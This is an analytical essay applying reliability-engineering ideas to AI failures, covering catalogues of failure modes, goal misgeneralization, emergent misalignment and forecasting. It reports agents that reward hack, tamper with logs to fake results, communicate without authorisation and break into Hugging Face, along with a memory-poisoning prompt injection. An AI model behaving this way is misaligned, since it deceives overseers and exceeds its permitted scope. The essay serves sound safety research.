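Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through an example in which a car has to recognise stop signs. The dangerous failure is missing a sign without warning that the result may be wrong, and the target is a probability below 0.2% per sign. In a test on 100,000 representative images of signs on German streets, the component must miss fewer than 149. At the target rate it would miss 200 on average, but the stricter limit gives 99.99% confidence that the true rate is below the target.

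The result applies only to signs like those in the test, but the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside its intended conditions. If 0.05% of uses fall outside them, the test must show a failure rate of at most about 0.15%. If more than 0.2% fall outside, no test result on German signs can meet the target. Engineers need expert judgement to estimate that share, because it depends on how people will use the car and how roads will change.

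This partly answers the objection in IEC 61508. Engineers don't have to foresee each failure if they can take a fair sample of the situations that might trigger one.

### Why identical copies give little protection

Engineers often protect against random failures by installing a second unit. The chance that both fail together is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

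If the failures are independent, the last term is B's ordinary failure rate, so the probability that both units fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software company's glossary, defines failures as dependent if this multiplication gives the wrong answer. In the table, each unit fails once in 1,000 uses, and the system fails only if both units do.

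| Second unit | Chance that it fails when the first has failed | Joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Different model with some of the same weaknesses | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| Same model, with random word choice | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| Identical copy, same input | Certain | 1,000 |

The identical copy adds no protection, because every input that makes the first unit fail also makes the second fail. The third row is for a hypothetical language model for which one question in 500 is hard. It gets hard questions wrong half the time and always gets the others right, so its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. Asking twice only halves the number of failures that get through. In a car, two copies might receive slightly different images from two cameras, which would give some protection, but engineers would have to measure how much.

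A more promising approach is to use different systems. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest running several pedestrian recognisers built from different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign that one may be wrong. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) also describes this kind of diversity as applicable to learned components. As with N-version programming, the systems may still fail on the same inputs. If two companies both collected few images of pedestrians at night, their recognisers would miss the same people and so would not disagree.

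Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite research in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. They also describe a simulation of self-driving cars in which an error in one module made errors in others more likely. Statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well.

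Sometimes the required failure rate is far below what a learned model can achieve. A large airliner's flight controls, for example, must not fail more than once in a billion hours. In such cases, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* recommends that engineers add a safeguard that does not depend on the model and can filter out its errors.

### What learning adds

In conventional development, engineers write down what a component should do and check each stage of the work against that specification. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can do this. A learned component gets a set of examples instead, and the set always leaves cases out. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain very few of them. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian, although partial rules are possible, such as rejecting any supposed pedestrian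 more than nine feet tall.

A programmer can find the line of the calendar program that mishandles leap years. When a network misses a pedestrian, there is usually no such line, because the weights that produced the mistake also contribute to correct answers. Developers can add examples and retrain the network, but this may cause failures elsewhere. Salay and colleagues warn that even a slightly different training set can rearrange a network's internal structure, and that retraining on the same data can also produce a different network.

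Where a network fails depends on how it generalised from its training examples. Two networks might both recognise 99.9% of the pedestrians in a test, but one might tend to miss people holding umbrellas and the other people in wheelchairs. An engineer who had catalogued the first network's failures would know little about the second's.

Salay and colleagues nevertheless conclude that failure analysis is the same for learned components as for other software, since a fault in either leads to an incorrect output for some input. This is reasonable for working out consequences, because missing a pedestrian is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but it doesn't help engineers predict which pedestrians the network will miss. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 does not account for failures caused by a component's inability to interpret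 its surroundings.

### What could play the part of load or damage?

When an aircraft lands, the load of the flight is gone but any crack growth remains. A difficult input leaves no such trace on fixed weights. If a network starts afresh each time, a hard question today does not make it more likely to fail tomorrow. Anything like accumulated damage must therefore be in the material the model is working from, or come from a change to its weights. There are four main candidates for load or damage:

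| Candidate | Nearest physical counterpart | What developers can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Load | The size of a deliberate change, such as noise added to an image | A general measure of how hard a new input will be for the model |
| Accumulated context | Damage that a fresh start removes | The length of the working record and the number of steps taken | A measure of which contents make failure more likely |
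| Optimisation strength | Load applied during training | The amount of training, and how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model | A law that holds across models and tasks |
| Retraining | Replacement of a part | The version in use, and its test scores before and after | Knowledge of new failures outside the tests |

Changed inputs are the easiest cause of failure to study. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier, attacked it with altered images at chosen noise levels, and counted its mistakes. This resembles a fatigue test at several stress levels, but the kind of attack matters as well as its size. For text, it is unclear what the size of a change should mean. Changing "It is now safe to restart the pump" to "It is not safe to restart the pump" alters one letter and reverses the meaning, while a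 paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning the same.

Accumulated context is closer to damage because it persists from one step to the next. The simulated share traders that continued another agent's drift did so because of the record they had been given, and a fresh record would have removed that influence. Developers can count the steps in a record, but the count may be as poor a guide to failure as an aircraft's age, because a short record containing one bad example could do more harm than a long, uneventful one.

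Optimisation and retraining change the weights, but normally before a version goes into use. If a system kept learning from its own experience, though, its weights could change between tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update that such a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests.

### Do component-failure methods transfer?

Two common engineering methods examine how failures of individual parts affect a system. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what would happen next. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, often calculating a probability for each.

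Khlaaf argues that neither method suits AI systems because both assume that parts break at random. Engineers know what a hardware part should do and can measure how often it breaks. Software failures come from the design, and engineers can't identify a design flaw from a component's failure rate. Accidents can also arise from interactions among parts that have not broken. She argues that AI adds a further difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about its code, often don't carry over to learned models.

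She recommends starting with the possible harms and with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which developers of automated vehicles already use. She notes that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and she wants a separate risk assessment for each use of a general AI model. Her method, adapted from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, ranks each hazard by its severity and its likelihood. But she calls the likelihood of AI failures an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope, so the method still lacks one of its two inputs.

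Pan and colleagues want to keep the established methods, including FMEA, and redefine some of their terms. Stress could mean altered inputs, and repair could mean retraining the model or restricting what it may do. Exposure, the amount of use over which engineers count failures, could be miles driven, hours of work or the number of times an agent uses a tool.

Pan and colleagues apply this approach to the 479 times that self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's slight fall could have been chance. These figures help track progress, but they don't explain the failures. A change of routes could also have lowered a rate, and the count misses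 dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. They acknowledge that there are no comparable field records for AI agents yet, and that incident reports can't be turned into a failure rate without a record of how much the agents were used.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Listing possible failures and their consequences does not require the failures to be random, so engineers can apply that part of FMEA to learned systems. Khlaaf's objection is stronger against borrowing a component's failure rate or multiplying several rates together, and Pan and colleagues share her concern about multiplication. Engineers can measure a rate directly if the system's job is narrow enough for them to sample the conditions it will operate in, as in the stop-sign example. They cannot sample conditions this way for a general-purpose assistant, because its users keep finding new things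 to ask of it.

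## Can the failures of AI systems be catalogued?

Engineers starting a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of a new pump can take most of their list of failures from older pumps. Researchers have had to build their lists for AI systems largely from scratch, using odd laboratory results, news stories, logs of agents at work, and the experience of people whose job is to attack software.

### How the catalogues are made

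Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming in 2018. A system games its specification when it satisfies the wording of its objective without producing the result its designers wanted, so the term covers reward hacking. In a famous example, a boat-racing program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows this example again. Such examples are useful because they let readers compare the intended goal with the one the designers wrote down. But anyone can submit an example, and people send in the cases they find interesting, so the list doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

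The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020 by the Partnership on AI, records harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. Its founders modelled it on aviation's accident records. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into a numbered incident. Journalists have rarely seen the logs of the systems they write about, so a labelling scheme from 2022 has annotators mark each technical cause as known or only potential.

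*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) catalogues failures in programs where several language-model agents share a job, such as writing software. Experts read about 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, and grouped the failures until new traces stopped producing new groups. The resulting catalogue, MAST, has 14 failure modes under three headings: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result.

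To test whether the categories were clear, annotators labelled the same traces separately. Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If two raters each mark a mode as present in 20% of traces, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, so an agreement of 94% gives a kappa of only 0.81. Cemri and colleagues also used a language model, whose kappa against the experts was 0.77, to label more than 1,600 traces.

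Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in 2025. The team started from its own attacks on agents and consulted other specialists. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. In one demonstration, the team used an ordinary email to plant a false instruction in an email assistant's memory. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% once the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying.

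Pan and colleagues propose a version of FMEA for AI, in which engineers record what could cause each failure, how they would detect it, and which controls would prevent or limit it. They sort failures into four levels, each with its own controls. The first level is a technical component, such as the model or a data source, where engineers might check sources. The second is the loop in which an agent acts, checks its work and stops, where they might add rules for stopping and undoing. The third is the agent's conduct, such as exceeding its authority, where they might restrict permissions. The fourth is the network of agents and people around it, where they might have someone independent verify the work.

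### One failure under two schemes

During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could only send test inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and earned a reward for doing so.

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware at the bottom to the reasoning and coordination of agents at the top. Applied to the copied library, their scheme and the four levels give different answers:

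| What happened | Pan and colleagues | Lin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exposed the hidden library | Level 1, technical component | Layer 3, system software |
| The agent kept going past the intended limits | Level 2, operational loop | Layer 11, agents |
| It copied what it should have recreated | Level 3, conduct | Layer 11, agents |
| Nobody noticed in time | Level 4, governance | Layer 9, monitoring |
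| Training rewarded the copying | No obvious place | Layer 10, learning |

Pan and colleagues treat failing to stop and exceeding authority as separate failures, while Lin and Zhang put both in the same layer. The last row matters most in practice because the reward made the agent more likely to cheat again. An engineer who used only the four levels might tighten the agent's permissions without changing how the task is graded.

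Pan and colleagues expect serious failures to spread across levels, and they place recent escapes from hacking tests at all four levels. Placing a single case at several levels is reasonable, but it makes failures hard to count. Two companies with identical incidents could publish quite different totals for "agent failures".

### Symptoms, mechanisms and missing entries

Most entries in these catalogues, such as an agent ignoring a message or stopping too early, are failure modes, not mechanisms. Authors who write about mechanisms often mix the two. Pan and colleagues' table of mechanisms includes both "incorrect prediction", which is a symptom, and a gradual change in the input data, which could cause incorrect predictions. High agreement between raters doesn't show that they understand the causes of failures. Two railway inspectors in 1850 could have agreed perfectly about which axles were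 broken without knowing anything about fatigue.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, come closer to a measurement. They study "meltdown", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts looping, contradicting itself or inventing results. To detect it, they take the agent's recent uses of software tools, five steps at a time, and calculate

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of those uses that went to each tool. H is zero if the agent used one tool throughout and highest if it used a different tool every time. A sudden rise to a high value counts as the start of a meltdown. This is a precise rule for finding a symptom, and Khanal and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. The rule would also miss an agent stuck calling a single tool over and over, although looping is part of their description of a meltdown.

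Broad categories of failure are more likely than narrow ones to still apply to a new generation of models. Reward hacking describes both the boat of a decade ago and the copied library, but nobody who knew only about the boat could have predicted the library. OpenAI reports that the hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have become more capable. MAST's narrower categories can miss new failures. Its second heading covers agents that cooperate badly, for example by withholding information. MAST has no entry for agents that cooperate effectively when they should not be in contact at all, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because Cemri and colleagues studied agents that developers had built to work together.

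No list of failures can be shown to be complete, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing. In the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is about n₁/N, where N is the number of failures observed and n₁ is the number of types observed exactly once. If 200 failures include six types that occurred once, the next failure has about a 3% chance of being a new type. The estimate assumes that the next failure will come from the same systems doing the same work, so it can't be relied on when a developer releases a new model. It would not have helped researchers anticipate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can lead to broadly harmful behaviour. They discovered it by accident.

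### The break-in at Hugging Face

Engineers found many failure mechanisms by investigating accidents, and in August 2026 AI researchers published two long investigations of an accident involving AI agents. In July, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack by having agents break into practice programs and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many agents got stuck and began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

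According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91. The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that any important removal is noted in the text.

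Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

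The investigators had an unusually full record of what happened. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also tampered with their own records to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false results. All the cases the investigators found were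 small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the transcripts unless those logs are separate.

### What caused it, and how sure are the investigators?

OpenAI identifies four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It has good evidence that the hard tasks contributed. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussions.

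OpenAI is less certain about how training produced these tendencies. It found that during one training run agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and had sometimes earned reward for it, which it says "may have contributed". It believes the unauthorised messages came from other training, in which agents were free to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues could not check either explanation, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Their account of the agents' motives is also tentative. Their analysis labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, but they had no time to inspect those labels carefully.

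As with the MD-11's bearings, people had seen earlier signs and misjudged them. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the board during the same kind of hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company eventually judged the break-in to be as much a failure of alignment (its models did not pursue the goals it intended) as of security.

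### Running the accident again

Metallurgists could recognise fatigue from the fracture surface of the MD-11's bearing, and other laboratories had already measured how such cracks grow. The Hugging Face investigators had no equivalent test for the inside of a model. They inferred causes from the circumstances and from what the agents had written, and listed conditions that made the behaviour more likely. The list is enough to suggest precautions, but nobody could use it to calculate when another group of agents would do the same.

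In principle, investigators can rerun an AI accident. They could give copies of the model the same tasks and change one thing at a time, for example removing the impossible tasks or closing the shared store. Thousands of interacting agents would not repeat the events of July exactly, so the investigators would need to compare rates across many runs. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had quarantined it and told them its own researchers could not use it either.

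OpenAI made one such comparison. It built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on the hacking tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is useful evidence about the effect of operating conditions, much like testing a Comet's cabin in a water tank, but it doesn't show which part of the training created the tendency. To find that out, OpenAI would probably have to retrain a model without the suspect tasks, at great expense.

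The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had a harmless reason for it. A simple text filter might stop an honest mistake, but a model deliberately subverting its developers would get around it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence after an air crash, whereas Wijk and colleagues depended on what OpenAI agreed to share.

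## Why does a trained system pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not trace the agents' behaviour to the training that produced it. Tracing behaviour to training is easier in small experiments, because researchers choose the training and can change one part at a time. The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization uses a video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

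In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated many different levels, so a network could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

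The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained network still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The score alone can hide this failure, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained network got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline player. The small difference could come simply from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

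Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common if the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels. This is a strong effect for a small change in the reward. If a player that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of those levels, which is less than 1% of all its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that networks trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere.

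More variety did not always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and these still relied on the cheese's usual location unless the region was quite large. So the amount of variety needed depends on the task, and none of these experiments provides a formula for calculating it.

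### How training selects a goal

In the original CoinRun levels, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the system learns. That depends on the learning process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and another goal matches the intended one in training but not in use. Both conditions are common, so the researchers expect inductive biases to determine the outcome in most cases.

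The researchers also expect these biases to favour goals that are simpler or that a network can achieve more often. In another of their games, a network earned a reward for each chest it opened, and needed a key for each one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

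This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to use for prediction unless someone can measure beforehand which goal is simpler for a given network. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour evidently mattered more than shape, but if the network had gone to the red line instead, the explanation that shape is simpler would have sounded just as reasonable.

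It can also be hard to identify the goal after training. The CoinRun network might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the network went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. Although both parts had learned from the same levels and the same reward, the network's moves suggested that its goal was to go right, while the critic's values suggested that the goal was to reach the wall.

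Langosco and colleagues propose a mathematical test for distinguishing goal misgeneralization from incompetence. They compare two probabilities for the path τ that a system takes: p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is following a fixed rule without one. The system's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average,

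p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-seeking system, and 0.0674 that the path of a stuck system did. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and the probability of each. Making that list is easy on a grid but, as the paper acknowledges, quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The test also classifies a failure only after it has happened.

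### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Systems trained without rewards have a similar problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested them on ordinary and altered photographs.

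| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones, and scores on one kind of alteration were only weakly related to scores on another.

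D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies predicted the probability of disease about equally reliably on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

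They distinguish this from cases in which the training data are misleading. A skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink would have helped any model do well on those photographs, so someone who examined the data could have predicted the problem. In the eye camera case, the data gave no such clue about which copy would behave differently.

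CoinRun lies between the two. The data did not determine the goal, but the networks made the same mistake in repeated training runs, so a developer who had seen one run could have predicted the next. When results vary between runs, a developer can only estimate how often each outcome occurs. Engineers face the same problem with fatigue, so they test many specimens. Researchers can afford to train a small classifier 50 times, but they can't afford to train the largest language models that often.

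### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also generalise from a narrow set of examples in a way that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some that expressed a willingness to harm people. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

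The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20% rate came from eight questions the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model answered that it would end the friendship, while a version of the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

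Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in just one run, so chance differences in training evidently mattered here too. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, and the two models affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights. But size accounts for less than half of the variation, so it is a weak basis for a forecast on its own.

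The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tested versions saved during training and found that stopping before misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93% of the coding skill. However, the last safe version came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for one model it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A developer could not use these results to set a stopping point in advance and would have to test saved versions frequently, as a mechanic would inspect a part whose cracks grow at an unpredictable rate.

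In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found less reason to expect that a model can learn the skill without the side effect. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the error on the training examples fell. They varied the training schedule for a model learning risky financial advice, but no version fitted the examples equally well and was meaningfully less misaligned. The two studies may be compatible, since the error on the training examples can keep falling after a model has mostly learned the skill. The studies also used different models and examples.

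### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o to find out why a model would learn something so much broader than its examples, as Betley's did. They first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused the effect Betley found with code, while training on correct advice did not.

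To see what had changed, these OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed. The most influential feature normally responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

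Their explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. When it later trains on bad advice, strengthening an unpleasant character reduces the training error by making that advice more likely. But the character is also associated with other kinds of bad behaviour, which the model acquires too. This resembles CoinRun, because "give bad car advice" and "behave like a bad character" both fit the training examples. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

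Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning erases earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. So the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, although it may make some cases worse.

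The persona feature is the closest thing to a damage variable in these experiments. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions and found that the feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. Unlike crack damage, the change was easy to reverse. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

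Engineers would want to know whether the feature works like stress intensity, with a given level always meaning the same amount of misalignment, but nobody has shown this across different models. The feature separated all the aligned and misaligned versions of GPT-4o in the main comparison, but different kinds of bad advice led to different patterns of misbehaviour, and none of these patterns corresponded to just one feature. The researchers were also explaining a known behaviour that was easy to reproduce, and they acknowledge that an unknown problem would be harder to find after long and varied training.

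### When reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour

Researchers supplied the bad examples in the fine-tuning experiments, but a model that learns reward hacking produces its own. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking then began to misbehave more widely. Wang and colleagues had found a more limited effect. Their model learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it still scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. The test had probably missed a real change, because the toxic persona feature was more active in this model too.

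*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can learn to treat its grader as something separate from the task. A trick that works on one test would then become a general strategy of satisfying whoever is checking. This could explain why cheating on code leads to deception elsewhere, but it does not indicate how much cheating is needed to produce other bad behaviour, or which behaviour will follow.

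If the spread depends on what a model associates with cheating, changing those associations might prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this idea by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The training tasks included 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. They may have changed the model's associations only superficially, or associations may matter less than the persona explanation implies.

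### Forecasts made before training

A developer would like to know what a dataset will do before training a model on it. Zhang and colleagues can partly predict this. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activity as it processed each test question, and used it to predict how harmful the answer would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. But they fitted their prediction formula to scores from models that had already been through the fine-tuning, so it is better at identifying which questions will get harmful answers than which datasets are dangerous.

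Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of a dataset without any training. They averaged the internal activity that its examples produced in a model, added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and treated the changed answers as the forecast. They used datasets that seemed to have nothing to do with a certain animal, person or place but could still change how often a model named it as a favourite. A search for keywords and a check by GPT-4o had both found nothing suspicious. For one model, the percentages were:

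| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The panda and UK forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too small, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so these forecasts were not truly blind. When they applied the method to insecure code, it correctly predicted a small rise in unsafe answers. But secure code caused a slightly larger rise in the same model, so this was not a successful prediction of emergent misalignment.

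The largest test so far is from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 failure modes, including flattery and reward hacking. A forecaster had to estimate how likely a given dataset was to significantly increase a given failure mode in a given model. They tested the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets they had not used to develop the method.

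Leading language models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. On a test set in which half the cases were real increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing. A method that combined four numbers did better, at 69.7%:

p / (1 − p) = exp(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here p is the probability of an increase, α is how often that failure mode had emerged in earlier training runs, and b is how often the model already showed it. An AI auditor inspected the dataset, and a second AI scored how coherently the data encouraged each failure mode. γ is the score for that failure mode, and B is the highest score for any of the 16. The weights w come from fitting the formula to earlier results, and B mattered most.

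In practice, a forecaster with this accuracy would raise many false alarms. Only about 22% of the original test cases were real increases. If the method were right 69.7% of the time for both kinds of case, then out of 1,000 cases it would catch about 153 of the 220 increases and wrongly flag about 236 of the other 780. About six in ten warnings would be false. That error rate might still be acceptable if a warning only led someone to look at the data more closely.

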